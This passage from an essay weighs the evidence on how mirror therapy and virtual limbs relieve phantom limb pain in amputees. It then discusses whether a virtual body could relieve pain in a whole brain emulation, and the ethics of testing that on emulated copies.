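In a sample of five people, a correlation must be at least 0.88 to be significant, so any significant result will look strong even if the true relationship is weak. Scans also offer many regions and several measures to compare with several pain scores, which makes a chance correlation more likely.

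### Why the scans cannot show what caused the relief

Even a reliable correlation would fit at least three explanations. The treatment may have corrected the map, which then relieved the pain. Hope or the end of a bad spell may have eased the pain, and the map may have changed because the patient hurt less. Or something else may have changed both. For example, patients who practise hard may also use the stump more, and the extra use could alter the map while the practice relieved the pain in another way. Makin and Flor accept that the treatment studies cannot distinguish cause from consequence.

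Suppose pain itself shifts the lip response towards the hand area by 1 mm for every extra point of pain. If a group of amputees took a sugar pill, and some improved by 3 points while others stayed the same, scans would show the lip response moving back 3 mm in those who improved and not at all in the others. Pain relief would correlate perfectly with recovery of the map, even though the treatment had not targeted the map.

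Randomised trials give better evidence, and the largest one with a brain measure does not support the map explanation of mirror therapy. In the trial by Gunduz and colleagues, the uncovered mirror affected neither pain nor the map of the motor cortex. Real brain stimulation shifted the map, but the relief it brought was associated with increased inhibition in the motor cortex. The trial was a poor test of the map explanation, however, because the researchers mapped the hand's part of the motor cortex in people who had lost a leg.

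Kikkert, Mezue and colleagues (2019), in *Neural basis of induced phantom limb pain relief*, came closer to testing cause by stimulating the missing hand's brain area directly. Fifteen arm amputees completed real and sham sessions without knowing which was which. One real session reduced pain by roughly 30–50% compared with the sham, for up to a week, and relief was associated with less activity in the missing hand's area. A treatment meant to restore the hand's territory might be expected to increase that activity, but the decrease fits the finding that the area is most active in people with the worst pain. Stimulation also affected other regions involved in pain, such as the insula, and activity there predicted the relief, so the relief may not have come from the sensory map.

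Montgomery and colleagues searched for studies published between 2015 and 2025 that measured both pain and brain changes, and found only seven. They conclude that the relationship between brain changes and relief is inconsistent. This is a better summary than the statement in their abstract that mirror therapy consistently reduced pain and normalised brain activity, because only two of the seven studies tested mirror therapy, and the trial by Gunduz and colleagues found neither effect. In another study, two people with phantom pain trained for six months with a prosthetic hand that provided sensation. Their pain fell by more than a third and their motor maps grew, but the two changes did not match. The review also notes that the link between reorganisation and pain is weak or absent in leg amputees. Most people in the trials of mirrors and headsets had lost a leg.

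Explanations based on mirror neurons have even less direct support. Most of the studies reviewed in *Mirror Neurons and Pain* inferred the activity of these cells from patients feeling better, without measuring it.

### Whether conflicting feedback hurts

The mismatch theory does not require a distorted map. *Motor Cortex Stimulation for Pain Relief* applies it to both frozen and movable phantoms. If a conflict between command and feedback causes pain, the wrong feedback should be able to cause pain in healthy people.

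McCabe and colleagues tried this in 2005 with 41 healthy volunteers. Each volunteer moved both arms or both legs with a mirror between them, sometimes together and sometimes in opposite directions. When the limbs moved in opposite directions, the volunteer saw one movement in the mirror but felt the hidden limb make another. Of the 41 volunteers, 27 reported unusual sensations, most often in that condition. They described numbness, pins and needles, and changes in a limb's temperature or weight, and some felt aching or pain.

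Conflicting feedback can make a limb feel strange without causing pain. In 2006, Moseley and colleagues disrupted healthy people's sense of where a limb was, which produced feelings of peculiarity, foreignness and swelling but no pain. In 2014, Wand and colleagues found that moving under conflicting feedback did not make healthy volunteers more sensitive to pain. As defenders of the mismatch theory can point out, a short experiment is a poor imitation of years without a limb, but this also means that these experiments cannot support the theory. The experiments also create a different kind of conflict, since the volunteers received misleading feedback and amputees receive none.

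### Whether owning a seen limb reduces pain

Virtual limbs might instead work by making people feel that the limb is their own. In 2009, Longo and colleagues applied painful laser heat to healthy people who were looking into a mirror. The heat hurt less when they saw what looked like their own hand in the right place than when they saw an object. Seeing another person's hand did not reduce the pain. This is good evidence that seeing one's own body can briefly reduce pain.

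It is less clear that an artificial limb has the same effect. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and a person's hidden hand at the same time until the rubber hand begins to feel like the person's own. Mohan and colleagues (2012) found that this illusion did not reduce pain from heat applied to the hidden hand. Boesch and colleagues (2016) reviewed bodily illusions in people with clinical pain and found limited evidence of relief, although mirror therapy and functional prostheses seemed promising.

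In the augmented-reality study by Thøgersen and colleagues, people who felt more embodiment had less pain. But embodiment did not change significantly over the two weeks, while pain fell by about a third, so an increase in embodiment is unlikely to explain the fall.

### What to expect from sight alone

The accounts differ most clearly over a patient who watches a lifelike limb move without moving or trying to move. None of the treatments quite matches this case, because mirror patients move the intact limb and most virtual-limb patients control what they see.

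| Account | Expected effect of sight alone | What a scan should show |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganisation | Gradual relief, if the sight reactivates the missing limb's area | The lip response moves back before or as the pain eases |
| Preserved map, with pain signals from the cut nerves | Little lasting relief | No lasting change while the nerve signals continue |
| Sensorimotor mismatch | Little relief, because there is no command for the sight to confirm | No need for the map to change |
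| Ownership | Relief while the limb is in view and feels like the patient's own, even if it is still | No need for the map to change |

The nerve account has some indirect support. In their 2022 review, Schone and colleagues found that stump pain was the factor most often linked to phantom pain. The stochastic entanglement hypothesis also predicts little relief from sight alone, unless watching leads patients to use the missing limb's circuits.

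Under the mismatch theory, the same virtual hand should relieve pain much better once the patient tries to open the phantom hand and sees the virtual one open. If the relief is equally good when the patient only watches, that is strong evidence against the theory and against any other account that depends on trying to move.

The mirror study by Foell and colleagues is closer to this test than most. According to Makin and Flor, the patients watched the reflection without moving the phantom, and their pain still fell by about a quarter. But they moved the intact hand throughout, and nobody in the study practised with the mirror covered.

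## Whether a virtual body could relieve pain in a brain emulation

Giving a brain emulation a virtual body would be the counterpart of giving an amputee a mirror. The writers on emulation discussed here consider what body an emulation would need and how to spare it suffering, but none of them proposes a virtual body as a treatment for pain or connects either subject to mirror therapy. The argument linking virtual bodies to mirror therapy is therefore an inference, as are the predictions and trial designs below, except where a named author makes them.

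Brain emulation is still a long way off. In September, Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded even a fly, and that running a full loop from sensation to movement on an intact map of a fly's neurons was still a research problem. *The Mousing Problem* (2026) credits the company Eon Systems with such a loop in March. But a map of neurons like this leaves out the exact strength and delay of each connection, so a model built from it may move a simulated body and still work quite differently from the fly's brain.

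### The bodies that emulation researchers have in mind

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes three linked programs. The first runs the brain. The second, the body simulator, turns the brain's motor signals into movements of a virtual body. The third tracks the surroundings and calculates what the body would see, hear and touch, and the body simulator sends the results back to the brain as nerve signals. A robot could replace the virtual body.

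They think a brain could run for a short time without any of this, but consider a body important for long-term function. Their evidence is a 1966 study in which people deprived of sensation or movement appeared to think and perceive less well within a few days. That is a good reason to provide a body, but it concerns mental deficits rather than pain.

Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish an adequate body, which gives the emulation enough information to function and act, from a convincing one, which feels nearly or exactly like the original. Early emulations would need only an adequate body. An emulated person could perhaps adapt to an equally basic environment, but would probably find it confining. Engineers could call a body adequate under this definition even if the emulation using it was in pain.

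In an interview with Gizmodo, Sandberg describes in more detail what an uploaded person would miss. Objects that did not vibrate in response to our actions would lose much of their character. Seeing depends on moving the eyes, so projecting patterns straight onto the visual cortex would not reproduce normal sight. Fear would feel different without butterflies in the stomach. Hormones and blood sugar probably matter too, although the body could be far less detailed than the brain, and Sandberg would leave out the spleen. He calls learning to use an extra pair of arms "a kind of inverse phantom limb problem", because the emulation would have the arms but no part of the brain able to control them. Gizmodo's report of one of his talks says that any emulated brain will need an emulated body in a simulated environment.

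In *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, Linssen and Lemmens (2016) argue that uploading would change a person's embodiment but could not abolish it. They see no clear boundary between controlling a body and thinking, because maps of the body and its surroundings appear throughout the brain, even in regions involved in planning and memory. They conclude that an uploaded person would still need a body, though not necessarily a human one, since software could route the same nerve signals to a different avatar. A delay or a conflict between the posture the person saw and the one they felt would spoil the illusion.

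This is a reasonable case for providing a body, but it doesn't show that an emulation would suffer without one. Thinking may continue when the body's signals stop, even if it relies on circuits that evolved to control a body. People with severe paralysis, for example, can think clearly.

Heft (2023), in *Virtual Embodiment*, builds on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's account of the phantom limb. In that account, a phantom arm persists because the person still experiences the world as a place to act with two arms. They still see a can of soda on the right of the desk as something to reach for with the right hand. Heft argues that a virtual world would produce a whole "phantom body" in the same way, even in an emulation with no physical body.

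If Heft is right, an emulation might have phantom sensations all over as soon as it had a world to act in. But phantom sensations are often painless, and Heft sets aside what kind of body the emulation used to have and whether it remembers that body. That history could be crucial for pain, because an emulation of someone who had lived with a painful phantom for years might differ greatly from an emulation of someone who had never been injured.

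The literature on suffering is mostly about how to treat emulations when nobody can prove that they feel anything. Sandberg proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones, so pinching an emulated mouse's tail would be wrong if pinching a real mouse's tail is. The accompanying rule, quoted in BioEdge, is to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system". In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg extends this to people and says that a suffering human emulation is as bad as a suffering human. The rule is a good reason to believe an emulation that reports pain, but it doesn't address whether a virtual body would relieve the pain.

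### The argument for a virtual body

Put as simply as possible, the argument runs:

1. An emulation that receives no signals from a body may feel something like phantom limb pain.
2. In people, seeing the missing limb relieves phantom limb pain.
3. The emulation keeps the mechanism behind that relief.
4. Therefore, seeing a virtual body would relieve the emulation's pain.

Amputation is a poor guide to whether an emulation would feel pain, because it injures nerves as well as removing the limb's signals. A nerve block stops the signals without cutting anything. Phantom pain was rare in the nerve-block study that Ortiz-Catalan describes, but the numbness lasted only hours, and an emulation might run for years. Spinal injury is closer in scale, and many people with it have pain in parts of the body that they can no longer move or feel normally. But they also have damaged nerve tissue, so their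 pain does not show that missing signals alone can cause pain.

It is also unclear what "no signals" would mean in practice, since a programmer has to choose a level of activity for the incoming nerve fibres. The nerves of a resting body are never completely silent, so silence would be abnormal, but random activity might resemble the firing of injured nerves. Sandberg and Bostrom mention recording normal activity from the nerves and spinal cord to check that a simulated body behaves realistically. Engineers could perhaps use the same recordings as harmless background input for an emulation that does not yet have a body.

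The claim that seeing the limb relieves pain in people is no better established. Pooled results from trials comparing mirror therapy with a covered mirror are compatible with the reflection adding no benefit. Many patients improve during mirror therapy, but the argument holds only if they improve because they see the limb.

The claim that an emulation would keep the mechanism looks safer, because the purpose of emulation is to copy mechanisms. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that reproduces both a brain's outputs and, at a chosen level of detail, its internal causes and effects. If the relief comes from changes in the brain, a sufficiently detailed emulation should be capable of it.

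Nobody knows how much detail is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current models largely omit neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that adjusts how neurons respond. Sandberg and Bostrom think including it is probably crucial, because it affects mood, learning and perception. Learning matters especially here because a course of mirror therapy usually lasts weeks and may work by gradually changing the connections between neurons. If it does, an emulation whose connections could not change might have phantom pain and be unable to lose it.

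Ordinary checks could miss such a defect. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, recommend testing an emulated person on a wide range of skills and warn that the effects of some biological processes are very hard to detect without specific tests. An emulation could talk and remember like the original and still respond differently to pain. One specific test could use the finding by Longo and colleagues that laser heat hurt less when people could see their own hand. Researchers could measure this reduction in a volunteer before the scan and look for it in the emulation afterwards. Finding it would show that the emulation had kept one brief effect of sight on pain, but not that weeks of practice would work as they do in people.

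There are therefore serious doubts about all three premises. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 50% chance of being true and that they are independent. The chance that all three are true is then 0.5³, or 12.5%. The chance that a virtual body would help is higher, because it could relieve pain in ways that the argument leaves out.

### What four accounts of the human relief predict

Explanations of the relief in amputees lead to different expectations for an emulation.

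| Account of relief in amputees | Would an emulation without a body hurt? | What should relieve the pain |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor mismatch | Probably, when it tries to move | A body that moves as commanded and returns matching signals |
| Motor effort | Possibly, through chance links between idle circuits and pain | Practice at moving the missing limbs, even without a visible body |
| Non-specific effects | No prediction | Any treatment that is convincing or absorbing |
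| Signals from damaged nerves | No, unless the emulation includes the damaged nerves or their signals | Correcting the signals |

If a mismatch between command and feedback causes the pain, an emulation without a body should be especially prone to it, because every movement it attempts will fail. A virtual body should help, but only if it moves as commanded, which it may not do at first. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that some motor learning takes place in the spinal cord, so an emulation of the brain alone would lose it. A generic simulated cord might adapt to the brain, but they estimate that this could take months of the emulation's own time, with the body "essentially paralysed" in the meantime.

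That is close to the conditions that are supposed to produce learned paralysis. On the mismatch account, a visible but unresponsive body could be worse than none. Including the spinal cord in the emulation would be an easy precaution. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate, the human spinal cord has only about 13.5 million neurons, roughly a ten-thousandth of the brain's number, and they expect that scanning and running it as well would add negligible work.

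Under Ortiz-Catalan's hypothesis, an emulation without a body also looks vulnerable to phantom pain, because the circuits for every limb would be idle. The remedy would be to use those circuits, for example by having the emulation steer a virtual car by trying to move its hands, as patients did in the 2016 trial. It wouldn't need to see a limb. Researchers could also compare attempted and imagined movement more cleanly than in people, because they could read the motor commands directly instead of inferring them from the muscles in a stump. A visible body would still be useful if it gave the emulation more reasons to move.

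The sceptical account has little bearing on whether an emulation would feel pain. It implies that an emulated person would keep the original's hopes and beliefs, and so might respond to any treatment that seemed impressive. Few treatments would seem more impressive than a new body. An emulation that had been alone with its pain would also have a world to explore, and this distraction might explain a large early improvement. If so, an absorbing environment with no visible body should work about as well, and much of the relief should fade as the novelty wears off.

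If the pain comes from damaged nerves, an emulation of the brain alone might not have it. But Linssen and Lemmens note that an upload could include the spinal cord and even the peripheral nerves, and a faithful scan of an amputee's nerves might reproduce the damage. Engineers could then replace the abnormal signals with normal ones, much as an anaesthetic blocks a patient's nerve signals.

An emulated amputee could also help show what sustains phantom pain in human patients. Suppose someone with long-standing phantom pain wakes as an emulation with normal signals in place of those from the stump. If the pain has gone, the damaged nerves were probably sustaining it. If it continues unchanged, the brain can sustain it without them. Uploading would change many other things at once, so to be confident that the nerves were responsible, researchers would have to restore the abnormal signals briefly,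 with the person's agreement, and see whether the pain returned.

Only one of the four accounts, the mismatch theory, gives the sight of a virtual body a specific role, and even then the body has to respond to commands. A body could also help under the other three, but for reasons that have little to do with seeing it.

### One missing limb and a missing body

Most patients in the trials had lost only one limb. Researchers often excluded people who had lost two, so there is least evidence about the patients who most resemble an emulation.

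It is hard to say whether this difference would help or hinder pain relief. An amputee using a mirror has to accept only one false limb on a real body that can still feel the chair and the floor, whereas an emulation would have to accept a whole body and its surroundings at once, with nothing familiar to relate them to. On the other hand, Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran suggested that vision influences amputees strongly because no real arm contradicts it, and an emulation would have no real body to contradict what it sees. The nearest human comparison would be people who have lost several limbs and use a full virtual body, but hardly anyone has studied them.

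A larger difference is that an emulation could receive touch and position signals from a virtual hand as well as see it. Therapists use mirrors because they cannot easily restore those signals from a hand that no longer exists. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a body simulator that would calculate how far each muscle and tendon was stretched and convert the result into nerve impulses. For touch, it would detect collisions between the skin and other objects and calculate the forces, perhaps a thousand or more times a second. Providing vision alone would needlessly reproduce the main limitation of mirror therapy.

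In that case, the closest human evidence would come from prostheses that return sensation, and there is very little of it. Most of the evidence comes from trials of mirror therapy, which an emulation might never need.

Researchers could test the senses separately by giving an emulation one of three virtual bodies: one it could see but not feel, one it could feel but not see, and one it could both see and feel. All three would respond equally well to commands. The emulation should be able to see its surroundings in every condition, because spending weeks in the dark is unpleasant in itself and would make the comparison less fair. If the second body relieved pain as well as the third, sight would be adding little. If only the third worked, agreement between the senses would probably be the important factor.

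The designers would also have to decide whether the new body could cause pain. Sandberg and Bostrom would trigger its pain receptors when it met excessive force or heat, but they think pain from simulated inflammation may be needlessly realistic. Leaving out the receptors would prevent pain from virtual burns and broken bones, but not phantom pain, which needs no receptor in the missing limb.

### Changing the pain directly

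Live Science reports that Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. Sandberg and Bostrom also mention simulated drugs, and imagine emulations using brain–computer interfaces with "perfect clarity and no risk of side effects". If researchers could reduce pain directly, treating it with a virtual body might seem pointless.

A faithful simulation of a drug should work about as well as the drug does, and drugs have a poor record against phantom limb pain. A programmer could do better by acting only on the relevant neurons, which no pill can do, but would first have to identify them. If Linssen and Lemmens are right that brain functions have no strict boundaries, it is unlikely that any part of the brain deals only with pain. Reducing activity in a region that is also involved in attention or emotion might relieve the pain by making the person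 care less about everything. The person might then report feeling fine, which would make the damage hard to notice.

Valid consent is also difficult to get, because someone in severe pain may agree to anything and an emulation may depend for its existence on the people asking. It would partly help to ask before the scan, when the person is free of that pain and can say which changes they would accept. Saving the emulation's state before the change would also help, because the emulation could then undo it. But restoring that state would erase everything the emulation had experienced since, and after living with the change it might not want to go back.

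How much a change threatens identity depends on what it alters. A temporary simulated anaesthetic seems no more threatening than a dentist's injection. Permanently rewiring the circuits that make pain unpleasant is closer to brain surgery, and might affect fear, caution and sympathy for other people's pain. A virtual body looks gentler because it changes the signals reaching the person, not the brain's program. But it isn't entirely neutral. Linssen and Lemmens cite experiments in which people changed their attitudes and behaviour to suit their avatar's appearance.

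Somebody also has to control the pain settings. Linssen and Lemmens quote a warning by Sandberg that anyone with access to the system could erase or change an emulation's mental states. A control that turns pain down can presumably also turn it up. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that such vulnerability is more a matter of institutional design than of individual ethics. For pain settings, it would be safer to let the emulation reduce its own pain, and to make it technically impossible for anyone else to increase it, than to rely on each operator to behave well.

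### Trials on copies

Copying an emulation could remove several of the problems that make the human trials hard to interpret. Researchers could save an emulation's state and start two copies from it, one with a responsive virtual body and one without. The copies would begin with the same pain, history and expectations, so neither regression to the mean nor chance differences between groups could favour either copy at the start.

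The copies would not stay identical. Sandberg and Bostrom note that emulations may diverge because of noise or chaotic dynamics, so some difference in pain would appear even if both copies received the same treatment. The advantage is still large. By the earlier calculation, a human trial needs 196 patients to detect a 10 mm difference. Suppose that scores vary as widely here, but that the final scores of two copies of the same person correlate at 0.9. The number of people needed, each copied once, is then

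n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 25² × (1 − 0.9) ÷ 10² ≈ 10.

The study would need slightly more than ten participants, because the formula underestimates the number required when samples are small. They would also have to be emulations of different people. Testing a thousand copies of one emulation would measure the effect on that person very precisely but reveal almost nothing about anyone else.

It is hard to test a covered and an uncovered mirror in turn on the same patient, because the benefit of the first can last into the second test. An emulation could also return to its saved state between treatments, which would remove any memory or effect of the first. Blinding would remain difficult, since an emulation would notice whether it had a body. The control copy could instead receive a body that responded slightly late, but this would work only if the copy didn't know what a normal delay felt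 like.

The moral problem is much harder to remove. In a human trial, the patients in the untreated group would have been in pain anyway, whereas an untreated copy exists only because researchers created it, already in pain. Ten untreated copies would mean ten more sufferers, because each would feel its own pain even if they were all "the same person". *Replication Ethics* (2017) considers how much ethical weight emulations carry, assuming that they are conscious and keep their personal identity even when several share one original.

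Deleting the untreated copy afterwards would not undo what it had felt. Live Science reports that Sandberg considers it an open question whether an emulation may volunteer for very painful experiments if the suffering copy will be deleted and replaced from a backup. Current standards for self-experimentation would forbid this, although he notes that views about acceptable risk have changed before. It is also unclear whether the original can consent for the copy, since both remember agreeing but only the copy has to live with the result, and it may change its mind.

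Keeping every copy also has a drawback. MercatorNet quotes Sandberg's argument that if we may not pull the plug on a biological human, we may not pull it on the equivalent emulation either, which could leave "a large number of emulation 'patients'". A trial that created 20 emulations in pain might create 20 long-term obligations.

*The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) warns that people could far too easily dismiss a human emulation as nonhuman and subject it to experiments that cause suffering. The risk would be especially high in trials on copies, because such trials have real scientific advantages and their subjects are easy to replace. A more defensible trial would compare two treatments that might both work, use emulations that already exist, and let any participant stop or switch treatments immediately, though it would need more participants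 and give a less precise answer. Leaving a copy untreated would be justifiable, if ever, only for a short time, when the pain is mild and the copy continues to agree.

### Providing a body on weak evidence

There are reasons to give an emulation a body regardless of what the mirror trials show. Sandberg and Bostrom consider a body important for long-term function, and Linssen and Lemmens consider it unavoidable. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a complete body would take around a hundred trillion operations a second, and a convincing environment for all the senses several hundred trillion, which they call a minuscule fraction of what the brain would require. Pain relief would be an additional benefit, and even a small chance of it would be a reason to offer a body early.

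It is less certain that a virtual body would be low-risk. Mirrors have caused grief, dizziness and more pain in some amputees, and a faulty virtual body could malfunction in every part at once. An emulation might also find it harder to escape. A patient can look away from a mirror or take off a headset, but an emulation can leave a painful body only if somebody has given it the means. It should therefore be able to disconnect all or part of the body without asking permission, and to pause itself. A paused emulation presumably feels nothing, so one in unbearable pain could stay paused until someone finds a better treatment, an option no amputee has. The danger is that nobody restarts it.

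The greater danger is that people will mistake a virtual body for a solution. A company that had installed one could announce that it had dealt with the pain, and dismiss later complaints as temporary problems of adjustment. That excuse would often be plausible, because new emulations probably would need time to get used to their bodies, and because some improvement usually follows any new treatment. Amputees can complain to someone outside the clinic, but an emulation might have no way to communicate except through the company.

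Several precautions would reduce this risk. Someone independent of the company should ask the emulation about its pain before it receives the body and at fixed times for months afterwards. The developers should say in advance how much improvement they expect and by when, and try something else if the pain has not improved that much by then. Nobody should withhold a simulated painkiller on the assumption that the body will be enough.

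Weak evidence can justify offering a virtual body to an emulation that is already in pain, because the emulation risks little by trying a body it can switch off. It cannot justify creating an emulation that is likely to suffer in the hope that a virtual body will help, because not creating the emulation avoids the pain altogether.
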